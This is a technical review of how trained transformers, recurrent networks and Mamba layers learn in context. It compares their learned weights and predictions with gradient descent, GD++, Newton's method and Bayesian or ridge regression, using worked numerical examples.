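Training one layer of linear attention produces weight matrices that match those of the hand-built construction. Deeper transformers learn a method that is faster than gradient descent, and researchers disagree about how to describe it.

### One trained layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on in-context linear regression. Each prompt had ten examples of a new hidden rule, with lists of ten numbers between −1 and 1 as inputs and noiseless targets. Each token held both an input and its target, as the construction requires, and the training loss counted only the prediction for the test input. As a control, they built the layer that takes one gradient step from zero and tuned its learning rate on 10,000 tasks.

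On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the control had the same average loss and nearly identical predictions. The sensitivities of their predictions, meaning how each prediction changes as the test input changes, also matched almost exactly. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are the temporary weights, so the two layers fitted almost exactly the same model to the examples.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether the trained layer uses the same procedure as the hand-built one. In one test, they rescaled the trained weights to the scale of the construction and averaged them with the hand-built weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals. This is stronger evidence of a shared procedure than matching outputs, because averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways usually produces one that performs poorly.

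They also gave both layers inputs from a wider range than in training, and the two got worse in the same way. The learning rate suits inputs between −1 and 1, so a gradient step overshoots on larger ones, whereas least squares would have handled noiseless inputs of any size.

Another test applied the trained layer many times in a row, although training had used it only once. The predictions soon diverged, as did those from repeated gradient steps at the tuned learning rate. Scaling every update by 0.75 made the loss fall steadily over 50 steps, at the same pace in both cases.

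The match between a trained layer and a gradient step depends on varied training data. A layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not learn the gradient step, but layers trained on more than 2,048 tasks matched it almost perfectly.

### Why a gradient step minimizes the training loss

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that when a single linear attention layer is trained on this kind of task, any weights that minimize the training loss make it take one gradient descent step from zero. The theorem assumes a single attention head, tokens that already pair an input with its target, and inputs and hidden weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The targets may contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

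The proof starts from the best prediction that any method could make from the examples. Under these assumptions, that is the prediction of ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. The layer's training loss then equals

$$L = C + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{w}_{\text{layer}} - \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{w}_{\text{layer}}$ is the temporary weight vector that the layer implicitly fits, $\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}$ is the ridge solution, and $C$ is the error that no method can avoid. The layer cannot reach the ridge solution, because that takes a matrix inverse and one linear attention layer only adds up products. The rest of the proof relies on symmetry. If all the inputs rotate together, or all the targets change sign, the resulting data are just as likely as before. A layer therefore gains nothing by favouring one direction, or by responding to terms that stay the same when the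 targets change sign. That leaves a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is one gradient step from zero.

Bayesian prediction minimizes the training loss, and a gradient step is the closest this architecture can get, though it isn't very close. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived a best learning rate of $n/(n+d+1)$ for noiseless data, given $n$ examples with inputs of length $d$. With ten examples and inputs of length ten, the rate is 10/21. A step of that size leaves about 52% of the squared error of always answering zero, while least squares would leave none.

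These theorems identify the lowest point of the loss, but training could in principle get stuck before reaching it. Mahankali and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) that training does reach it in the one-layer case, at least for idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Inputs rarely vary equally in every direction. When they don't, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. In the version that Mahankali and colleagues analyse, this matrix is the inverse of the inputs' covariance $\Sigma$, provided that the hidden weights themselves have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Ahn and colleagues instead draw the hidden weights from a standard bell curve. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, their optimal layer multiplies the gradient by

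$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If two directions have variances 4 and 1, the inverse covariance would make the multiplier four times as large in the second direction. With 1,000 examples per prompt, the layer's ratio is almost four. With ten examples it is only about three, because the second term in the denominator brings the multipliers closer together when examples are scarce. Training stores these multipliers in the weights, so they suit the distribution of training prompts and are not computed from each prompt.

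Changing the targets has less effect than changing the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule with random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. They required only that rotating the inputs or reversing the sign leave the distribution of functions unchanged. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, though perhaps with a different learning rate.

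In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that for targets of the form $y = f(x^\top w) + \varepsilon$, linear attention extracts only the linear component of $f$, and the remainder acts as additional noise. For example, if $z = x^\top w$ follows a standard normal distribution and $f(z) = z^3$, the linear component is $3z$, and the remainder $z^3 - 3z$ acts as noise with variance 6. If $f(z) = z^2$, there is no linear component for the layer to learn.

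### Why deeper networks beat gradient descent

A stack of $K$ linear attention layers can perform $K$ gradient steps, but training finds something better. In their regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks generally had a lower loss than the same number of plain gradient steps with tuned learning rates. A variant that they call GD++ described the stacks much better. At each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs:

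$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is a small number. One attention head can change these inputs while it updates the targets, so the next layer receives the changed inputs.

GD++ helps, for example, when a prompt has the inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which make the loss four times as steep along the first coordinate as along the second. A plain gradient step uses the same learning rate for both. A rate that suits the steep direction is too low for the flat one, and even the best compromise leaves 60% of the error in each. With $\gamma = 1/7$, GD++ shrinks the inputs to $(6/7, 0)$ and $(0, 6/7)$, which makes the loss equally steep in both directions. One more step at the right rate then fits both examples exactly.

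A trained network uses the same $\gamma$ for every prompt, so it needs a value that works well on average. With 25 examples per prompt, training produced $\gamma = 0.099$. Across 10,000 such tasks, the steepness of the loss in different directions ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. GD++ changes a steepness of $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces the largest possible ratio to about 16 at that $\gamma$. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that this reduction is why the trained networks converge faster.

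GD++ matched a trained network that applies the same layer twice, with only two tuned numbers, $\eta$ and $\gamma$. Averaging the trained weights with those of the construction again left the loss unchanged. A network with five separate layers needed ten numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. GD++ then reproduced its predictions almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random starting points. The rescaling of the weights may have been too simple, since layers can also compensate for one another. Still, the evidence that the deeper network implements GD++ comes mainly from its behaviour.

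Ahn and colleagues gave the multi-layer results some theoretical support. They fixed most of the weights at zero and studied the rest. For two layers with standard normal data and symmetric weight matrices, they proved that two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate achieve the lowest loss. For any number of layers, they proved the weaker result that the training loss is flat, or arbitrarily close to flat, at some weights where each layer takes a gradient step preconditioned by the inverse covariance. When they also let the layers change the inputs, a similar point corresponds to a generalized GD++. They showed that the loss can have several flat points, and a flat point need not be the minimum.

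The paper's experiments with three-layer networks suggest that training does reach this solution. The inputs had length five, with one direction having a sixteenth of the largest variance. The loss fell almost to zero, and the learned matrices approached the inverse covariance up to scale, rather than the multiple of the identity matrix that plain gradient descent would require. In the version that could also change its inputs, the step sizes grew from layer to layer. This fits the GD++ explanation, since later layers receive better-conditioned inputs and can take larger steps.

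### Training on next-token prediction

These experiments supplied examples in ready-made pairs and trained the network for nothing except learning from them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, von Oswald and colleagues dropped both conditions. They generated sequences from simple dynamical systems, in which a matrix turns each state into the next:

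$$h_{t+1} = W^* h_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The model reads the states one at a time and predicts the next one. Each sequence has its own random matrix $W^*$, which the model has to infer from the states so far. In a harder version, the model receives only a few measurements of each state. In another, the state passes through a random nonlinear network before the matrix multiplies it.

Fitting a matrix by gradient descent requires pairs of consecutive states, but each token here contains only one state. After training, the first layer formed these pairs. In a standard seven-layer softmax transformer, each position in the first layer attended to itself and the position before it, regardless of content. Von Oswald and colleagues checked what the layer had copied using linear probes, which are linear regressions that try to recover some quantity from a network's activations. A probe on the first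 layer's output recovered the previous state almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older states. When the model saw only partial measurements, the probes recovered several of the previous tokens. The task requires this because determining one state takes several partial measurements.

An earlier paper by von Oswald and colleagues has a smaller example of the same thing. They gave a two-layer network its inputs and targets as separate tokens, and it learned to match one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. The first layer apparently copied that token, and the second took the gradient step. They could train this network only with a softmax in the first layer, although the copying construction also works without one.

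To study the layers after the copying, von Oswald and colleagues went back to linear attention with ready-made pairs in *Uncovering*. One layer again learned one gradient step, this time starting from a learned initial matrix instead of zero. In six-layer networks, the weight matrices consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity, so the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head in each layer with 16 and get almost the same loss. Averaging the compressed and original weights also barely affected the loss. They found the 16-parameter formula hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to an optimization algorithm they had derived.

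That algorithm differs from stacked gradient steps, which become biased when tokens cannot attend to later ones. It leaves the gradient step until the end. The earlier layers multiply the current state $s_t$ by an approximation of

$$\Big(S_{t-1} S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the previous states and $1/\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. If the inverse is accurate, a single gradient step gives the exact ridge regression answer. Attention layers can approximate the inverse by adding up a series. For a single number $a$ between 0 and 2, the series is $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, so for $a = 0.5$ the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Each layer can add one term, and a variant with a correction from the previous step converges faster.

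If trained networks do something like this, the state multiplied by the inverse should appear in their activations. Von Oswald and colleagues found it there using probes, more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts. They also found the upcoming state, again with increasing accuracy. They conclude that the network improves both its prediction and its preconditioning from layer to layer. Probes can show that a quantity is present, but not that later layers use it. However, the researchers also found that a $k$-layer network had almost the same prediction error as $k$ steps of their algorithm at every context length. They had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the network, so the agreement is not just a result of fitting.

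Full transformers with softmax, MLPs and layer normalization gave similar probe results and error curves. Because the theory requires linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear layers to imitate individual softmax layers and swapped them in. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing layers from the second onward barely changed the error. Replacing the first layer failed, because copying there needs softmax's sharply focused attention.

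The swap also counts against another explanation of in-context learning, induction heads, which are two-layer circuits that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied in language models. An induction head looks for the past token most similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed it. This matching requires a strongly nonlinear softmax. Retrieval also works badly in many dimensions, where close matches are rare. In these experiments, its error grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of regularized least squares hardly changed. Both explanations include the copying step in the first layer, so finding that step does not favour either.

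The same trained transformers could also solve linear regression, a task they had never seen, without further training. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them prompts in the format $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$. The error rose briefly at first, then fell as examples accumulated, much as GPT-3 improves with examples in its prompt. The early rise is caused by unwanted pairs that copying creates, such as $(y_1, x_2)$. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n-1$ of them. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs had a similar early rise, so the effect isn't specific to transformers. Training a single separator token to go between the examples reduced the error considerably.

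Other researchers have reported the same early rise in large language models. This does not show that the cause is the same, but the rise is a specific result that the theory was not designed to produce.

### Newton's method and Bayesian prediction

An algorithm that approximates a matrix inverse already differs from plain gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that trained transformers are closer to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In its iterative form, the method improves an estimate $m$ of $1/a$ by replacing it with $m(2 - am)$. For $a = 0.5$, starting from 1, the estimates are 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. The series in the previous section needs seven additions to reach 1.992, compared with three steps of Newton's method, and the gap widens rapidly with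 further steps.

This difference in speed makes the two accounts testable. Fu and colleagues read a prediction from each layer of a transformer trained on linear regression and counted how many steps each method needed to match it. Each successive middle layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations, while the number of gradient steps needed to match each additional layer grew exponentially. The transformers also did well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, a condition that badly slows gradient descent but not Newton's method.

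That rules out plain gradient descent for these deeper models, but not GD++. In GD++ each new input contains a product of three current ones, so the degree of the polynomial that the network computes can triple with every layer. With ordinary gradient descent, the degree grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Ahn and colleagues also compare their preconditioned solution to Newton's method, but their preconditioner comes from the training distribution, while Newton's method computes one from the examples in the prompt. Prompts whose covariance differs from the training data would therefore distinguish the two, because a preconditioner stored in the weights would no longer fit.

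Bayesian accounts describe what the network predicts more than how it computes the prediction. They are easier to test with noisy targets, because the Bayesian prediction in Garg and colleagues' task is then ridge regression, with a penalty that depends on the amount of noise, rather than least squares. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers with enough capacity match ridge regression in this case. Least squares alone cannot explain that result, but a gradient method that minimizes a loss with the same penalty can. Von Oswald and colleagues in fact describe the algorithm in their *Uncovering* paper as Bayesian inference of the most probable matrix, carried out by optimization.

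A sharper test is to vary the number of training tasks. Suppose that training uses only two hidden weights, 1 and 3, and a new prompt comes from a rule with weight 5. The ideal Bayesian predictor for that training set gives probability only to 1 and 3, so it converges to 3, while ridge regression moves towards 5 as the examples accumulate. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports that, below a threshold number of training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor restricted to those tasks and failed on new ones. Above the threshold, it behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks, although the restricted predictor would have been optimal on its training data.

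"Non-Bayesian" in their title refers to this departure from the optimum for the actual training set. Ridge regression is still the Bayesian answer if every weight vector is possible and their probabilities follow a bell curve. The network generalizes from a finite list of tasks to the whole family, plausibly because a general procedure is easier for it to represent than a long list. The single linear attention layer behaved similarly, learning the gradient step from a few thousand tasks but not from 128.

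### Softmax attention and nonlinear tasks

Softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely than linear attention does. In the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. For a small score $a$, the exponential is roughly $1 + a$, and the 1 adds an offset that a second head can subtract. With scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the difference of the exponentials is $1.105 - 0.905 = 0.200$, which is again proportional to the score. The trained two-head models learned this arrangement, and their loss was much lower than with one head, though still slightly above that of gradient descent. Layer normalization also made the match worse.

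Linear regression is a task that suits linear attention, so it may make softmax look worse than it is. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification instead. Each prompt contains labelled points on the surface of a sphere. The classes come from hidden prototype points that change with every prompt, and each point belongs to the class of its nearest prototype. In their construction, a softmax layer outputs the class scores

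$$c \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \frac{\exp(x_i^\top x / \sigma^2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(x_j^\top x / \sigma^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the point to classify, each $y_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 for the correct class, and $c$ and $\sigma$ are set by the trained weights. Since all the points have length one, $\exp(x_i^\top x/\sigma^2)$ measures similarity, falling with distance. The sum of labels times similarities is a gradient step from zero for a model that is linear in a very large set of nonlinear features. This method is called kernel gradient descent, and it needs only the similarities between points, not the features themselves. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that depends on the context and shrinks when many examples lie close to $x$.

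Dragutinović and colleagues report that trained linear and softmax layers both use the solutions they constructed, and that softmax does better in the harder settings. They attribute its advantage to both the shape of the similarity function and the variable learning rate. The gradient description adds little here, because one kernel step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a vote among the examples in which closer ones count for more. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted this equivalence and argued that the two views differ only with several layers, when later steps can correct earlier errors.

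*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs multi-layer softmax transformers in which each layer takes exactly one step of normalized gradient descent on a classification loss, so the size of the step does not depend on the size of the gradient. It also proves that training can produce such a network. The training is unusual in that a single layer learns to reproduce one gradient step and is then applied repeatedly. The proof therefore shows that softmax layers can learn the algorithm when it is the training target, but not that they would learn it from labels alone.

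The older proposal for nonlinear regression was that MLPs compute features and attention fits a linear model to them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random height and phase, with ten points per prompt. They compared a transformer block, made of an MLP and a linear attention layer, with an MLP whose output layer takes one explicit gradient step. After training, the two produced similar curves both before and after the update. In the *Uncovering* experiments, which used full transformers trained on nonlinear systems, probes could recover the system's own nonlinear features from the early MLP layers. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which the attention layers compute polynomial or spline features themselves, instead of relying on MLPs for them. These layers replace the softmax with a ReLU, a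 function that sets negative numbers to zero.

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, suggest caution in using such constructions to predict what a trained model will learn. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) compares types of attention on SARSA, a standard rule for updating estimates of how much reward an action will bring. A softmax head can only approximate this update. Two ReLU heads can reproduce linear attention exactly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$. After training on 100 tasks, the average reward on new tasks was 0.290 for linear attention and 0.104 for two softmax heads. Although two ReLU heads can reproduce linear attention, they scored only 0.055, less than the 0.112 of a single ReLU head. With 5,000 training tasks, linear attention matched its teacher algorithm,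 while softmax levelled off early.

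## What small trained recurrent models learn

A gated recurrent layer can hold the same sum of value-key products as linear attention, but only with a particular arrangement of weights. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether training produces that arrangement. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate an attention layer, and then trained one on in-context regression without giving it any attention outputs.

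### Copying an attention layer

The first experiment trained a gated linear recurrence with 100 memory units (the student) to copy a linear attention layer with random weights (the teacher), whose input and output vectors had length 4. Over nearly a million training steps on random 32-token sequences, none of them repeated, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs with a loss of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

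To see how the student produced these outputs, Zucchet and colleagues removed every unit whose incoming or outgoing weights had all gone to zero. Removing these 86 of the 100 units left the network's function unchanged. Of the remaining 14, ten had a memory factor of 1 and kept running totals, while four had a factor of 0 and held only the current token. These counts match the compact construction exactly, because a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix of key-value products has ten distinct entries and the query has four. The more obvious construction would have used 20 units. A small penalty on large weights during training probably helped the network learn the compact one.

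Ten of the 14 units held running totals. A linear regression on these recovered the teacher's key-value products almost perfectly, and a regression on the other four units recovered its queries. The output gate should multiply the two together. Both networks only add and multiply, so their response to a single token is a polynomial in that token's entries. Two polynomials with the same coefficients agree on every input, including inputs far outside the training range. Comparing coefficients is therefore a stronger test than comparing predictions on new data, though it is possible only because the networks are so simple. The normalized distance between the two sets of coefficients was about 0.0004.

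One part of the student looked different from the construction. Of the thirteen products remaining at the output gate, three had weights that didn't match the construction's form, but their sum was equivalent to a single product that did. Merging the three raised the loss slightly, and a little more training brought it back down.

The student reliably matched the teacher only when it had about twice as many units as the construction requires. It needed fewer units when the teacher's matrices had low rank. For a teacher with vectors of length 12 and matrices of rank 6, the loss dropped at around 42 units, as the low-rank formula predicts, whereas the student would need 90 units for a full-rank teacher of that size.

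### The same gradient step, without a teacher

The copying experiment shows that a recurrent network can learn attention when trained to reproduce attention's outputs, but not that it would do so without that target. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained the same type of network, now with 80 memory units, on in-context linear regression. Each prompt had 12 noiseless examples of a hidden rule that turns three numbers into three others, with each input and its target in the same token.

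The trained network had a loss of 0.0945, against 0.0947 for one gradient step from zero at the best learning rate. Always answering zero would give a loss of 0.5, so both leave about 19% of that error, while least squares would leave none. A single linear attention layer can do no better than one such gradient step.

The polynomial test shows that it got there in the same way. When the network processes a single token, the key and the query come from the same input, so a gradient step should produce terms of the form $x_1^2 y_1$, $x_2^2 y_1$ and $x_3^2 y_1$ in the first output, and nothing else. Their coefficient should equal the best learning rate, which for this task is

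$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{12 + 3 - \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.0676$$

The trained network's coefficients for the three terms were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682, and all its other coefficients together had a norm of about 0.006. As the number of units increased, the loss fell to the level of the gradient step at around 12 units, the size of the low-rank construction for this task.

In this case, it is fair to say that the recurrent network and the linear attention layer learn the same mechanism. This is a little less surprising given that linear attention is itself a recurrence. The result does not support any conclusion about softmax attention.

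### The best learner was the one least like attention

Zucchet and colleagues repeated both experiments with LSTMs, GRUs and the LRU, the linear recurrence with an output gate. On the copying task, with vectors of length 6, the LSTM did about as badly as the GRU, even though a single LSTM layer can approximate linear attention and no stack of GRUs can copy it. Adding an input gate to the LRU made it much better at copying. Replacing its gates with an MLP of the same size made it much worse, so the gates' multiplication seems to matter more than the number of weights.

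The ranking was different on regression. The test used hidden rules whose weights had twice the variance of those in training. Given enough parameters, the nonlinear recurrent networks all beat one gradient step, and the GRU did best, even though its architecture is the furthest from attention. But among the versions of the LRU, those that copied attention better also learned better in context.

A recurrent network can learn from examples without attention's mechanism, and across architectures, the presence of that mechanism does not indicate that a network learns well. One gradient step from zero is easy to outperform. A GRU's gates depend on the previous state as well as the current input, so its update can depend on its current estimate, which could allow it to correct earlier errors. The gated linear recurrence instead adds a term that depends only on the input. Zucchet and colleagues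 suggest that the nonlinear networks use a more sophisticated mechanism, but they did not analyze the trained GRUs to identify it.

### A trained Mamba layer

Mamba has the multiplications the construction needs and a decay that depends on the input. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved what one simplified Mamba layer learns. Their layer has no convolution, side gate or MLP. Each token holds an input of length $d$ and its target, and the query token has 0 in place of the target. They fixed the matrix $A$ and the step size $\Delta$, and trained only the weights that produce $B$ and $C$ from each token. They started from random weights and used gradient descent on the expected squared error.

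Under these conditions, the part of the state that affects the prediction ends up following the rule

$$\tilde{h}_l = \alpha\, \tilde{h}_{l-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, y_l x_l, \qquad \alpha = 2^{-1/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is a constant set by training. To predict, the layer multiplies this state by the query input (and by one more factor of $\alpha$). Since $y_l x_l$ equals the hidden weight vector $w$ on average, the state gradually turns towards $w$ as examples arrive.

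Most of the proof concerns whether training gets there, because it could stall at a point where the layer ignores some entries of the input. Jiang and colleagues show that, with a large enough state and a small enough learning rate, training from random weights avoids these points with high probability and then converges exponentially fast.

The upper bound on the final loss, $3d(d+1)/2N$ for inputs of length $d$ and $N$ examples, is rather loose. With $d=4$ and $N=30$, the bound is 1, while the exact theoretical loss is 0.2954. Trained layers with only 8 state units had an average loss of 0.2933 over ten runs. Always answering zero would give a loss of 2, and least squares would give 0. In the main simulation, with 80 state units and 50 examples, the trained matrices had the predicted form and the state became steadily better aligned with $w$.

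Jiang and colleagues also explain that an older state-space model of the same size could not do this because, with fixed $B$ and $C$, a single layer never multiplies a target by its input. Their argument covers only one layer, and networks with nonlinear steps between layers could multiply the two in some other way.

### Online descent or a fading average

According to Jiang and colleagues, the trained layer performs a variant of online gradient descent, which they contrast with the single batch step of a transformer. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Genuine online gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a current estimate $w$, updates it by

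$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w^\top x)\,x = w + \eta\,(yx - xx^\top w)$$

The update rule of the Mamba layer, rearranged to look as similar as possible, is

$$\tilde{h} \leftarrow \tilde{h} + (1-\alpha)\,(\beta y x - \tilde{h})$$

Online gradient descent and the Mamba layer both take one example at a time and move the estimate towards $yx$. Online gradient descent also subtracts $xx^\top w$, which comes from the model's prediction for the current input, while the Mamba layer subtracts a fraction of its whole state, whatever the input is. For inputs with independent entries of variance 1, $xx^\top$ averages to the identity matrix, so the two rules agree on average, though they can differ a lot on any single example.

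Suppose the current estimate is 2 and the next example is $(2, 4)$. The estimate fits this example with zero error, so online gradient descent does not change it. The Mamba rule with $\beta = 1$ and $1 - \alpha = 0.1$ moves it to $2 + 0.1\,(8 - 2) = 2.6$. The example $(0.5, 1)$ also fits perfectly, but the Mamba rule would move the estimate from 2 to 1.85. The layer never computes the error between a prediction and a target, and its estimate settles only because these movements cancel out over many examples.

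The two examples from the earlier problem, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$, show how this affects the role of data order. All three rules below start from zero with a learning rate of 0.2. The first two average over the examples, and the fading sum gives the older example half the weight of the newer one.

| Rule | Weight after $(1,2)$, then $(2,5)$ | Weight after $(2,5)$, then $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One batch step | 1.2 | 1.2 |
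| Fading sum | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Online steps with an error term | 2.08 | 2.0 |

Order affects the fading sum only because an example's position sets its weight, whereas in the online steps the first example changes the error on the second. The state of the Mamba layer is a weighted sum of the products $y_i x_i$, which is equivalent to one gradient step from zero with more weight on recent examples. This is much closer to linear attention than to the online steps.

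Even the fading comes from the step size $\Delta$, not from training. Jiang and colleagues fixed $\Delta$ so that the memory of an example halves over the length of the prompt. A smaller $\Delta$, with larger values of $B$ to compensate, would improve the layer's predictions by making the weights more equal, as in linear attention. With inputs of length 10 and 70 examples, the layer's best loss under their assumptions is 0.7022, compared with 0.6790 for the best linear attention layer. The whole difference arises because 70 examples whose weights fall by half across the prompt carry about as much information as 67 equally weighted ones.

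They did test one related assumption, that $\Delta$ should not depend on the token. When they initialized the relevant weights randomly and trained them too, the norm of those weights fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 passes through the data, though it had almost stopped falling by the end. This only partly supports the assumption, and it doesn't show what overall value of $\Delta$ training would produce.

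The statement "Mamba learns online and transformers learn in batches" therefore describes a small difference in weighting when a prompt follows a single rule throughout. The difference would matter more if the rule changed partway through, because a fading memory gradually drops the examples that no longer apply.

### Deeper Mamba networks

The full Mamba architecture has many layers, with convolutions and gates that the proof leaves out. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained three models on Garg and colleagues' regression task: a 24-layer Mamba, a 12-layer transformer and a network of S4 layers (the older state-space model with fixed matrices). Each had about 9.5 million weights. Inputs again had 20 entries, but their variance differed by direction, in proportion to $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on down to $1/400$. Each training prompt had 40 examples.

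Mamba and the transformer both came close to least squares on the training distribution and several others, for prompts no longer than those in training. S4 did much worse in every test. This result fits Jiang and colleagues' argument about fixed matrices, although it comes from a deeper network.

To see how predictions develop across layers, Grazzi and colleagues fed the activations after each layer to the network's final output step. They corrected each layer's result with two numbers, a scale and a shift, fitted on ten held-out examples per task. They used so few because a probe with many adjustable weights can learn to solve the task itself. After the first few layers, the results needed little correction, so the intermediate activations were already in the format of a prediction.

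In both architectures, the error on linear regression fell by a roughly constant fraction with each layer. Grazzi and colleagues see this as strong evidence that both use an iterative method, though they call their insights into the mechanism preliminary. Stacked gradient steps would produce this kind of refinement across layers, but so would Newton's method, and so might any deep network in which each layer adds a small correction to the last. The pattern also depends on the task. When the hidden rule was a decision tree, the error in both networks stayed high for more than half of the layers, which doesn't look like step-by-step descent.

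Both networks also beat 24 steps of plain gradient descent and of GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues had matched to trained transformers. The comparison with plain gradient descent is weaker evidence than it looks because Grazzi and colleagues set the learning rate to $2/(L+\mu)$, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. This rate gives the best guarantee for the slowest direction over many steps, but it works poorly for 24 steps on such uneven data. If $L = 400$ and $\mu = 1$, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by about −0.995, so it overshoots and lands almost as far away on the other side. A rate half as large would remove nearly all of that error in one step. The comparison does suggest that Mamba isn't running gradient descent at the rate they used, but this tells us little because few people would have expected it to.

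With more than 40 examples in the prompt, all three trained Mamba networks got substantially worse, while two of the three transformers barely changed. A sound learning algorithm should benefit from more data. With 160 examples, Mamba's error fell through the middle layers and then rose again towards the end. One possible explanation is that the layers add up contributions from the examples without dividing by the number of examples, so four times as many examples produce steps four times as large. Gradient descent diverges in this way when its steps are too large. But the same curve could come from any computation that training has tuned to prompts of one length.

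### Gates that transform the targets

Letey and colleagues found that a single linear attention layer learns nothing from a target with no linear part, such as $y = z^3 - 3z$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the input's entries and has a standard normal distribution. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) proves that Mamba's gate lets it learn from such targets.

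Their targets are a fixed polynomial of $z = \beta^\top x$, plus or minus a small amount of noise $\tau$. The direction $\beta$ changes with every prompt, but it always involves the same $r$ of the input's $d$ entries. Training can therefore store the polynomial and the list of relevant entries in the weights, so the model only has to get $\beta$ from the prompt.

The network is a single Mamba layer followed by a small MLP, and the researchers add all squares and pairwise products to the input beforehand. They fix the gate so that it depends only on the target and so that the layer forgets almost nothing. For a query $x$, the layer then computes

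$$\sum_{j} \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{y_j}{\rho} + b\right) y_j\; \phi(x_j)^\top \big(\gamma \odot \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the expanded input, $\gamma$ contains one trained weight per feature, $\rho$ and $b$ are fixed numbers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Without the sigmoid, this would be one gradient step from zero with a fixed preconditioner. The sigmoid replaces each target $y_j$ with a nonlinear function of $y_j$.

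Applying a nonlinear function to the targets lets the layer estimate $\beta$ even when the targets are uncorrelated with the inputs. For $y = z^3 - 3z$, where $z = \beta^\top x$ is standard normal, the product $yz$ averages to zero, so summing targets times inputs gives no information about $\beta$. The product $y^3 z$, however, averages 324. A nonlinear function of $y$ generally contains some $y^3$, so the sum of transformed targets times inputs points towards $\beta$. The layer passes an estimate of $\beta^\top x$ (or of its square, if the polynomial is even) to the MLP, which applies the polynomial. Oh and colleagues call this test-time feature learning, because the network finds the relevant direction from the prompt. The estimate still uses a single sum over the examples, and one can reasonably describe it as a gradient step on transformed targets.

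Training took a single gradient step on $\gamma$, then fitted the output weights of the MLP while its inner weights stayed at random values. The average absolute error on new prompts is then at most $\tau$ plus a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching this error takes on the order of $r^3$ examples per prompt, or $r^6$ for an even polynomial. In an earlier analysis of linear transformers, the exponent of $r$ grew with the degree of the polynomial, so Mamba's advantage is clearest for polynomials of high degree.

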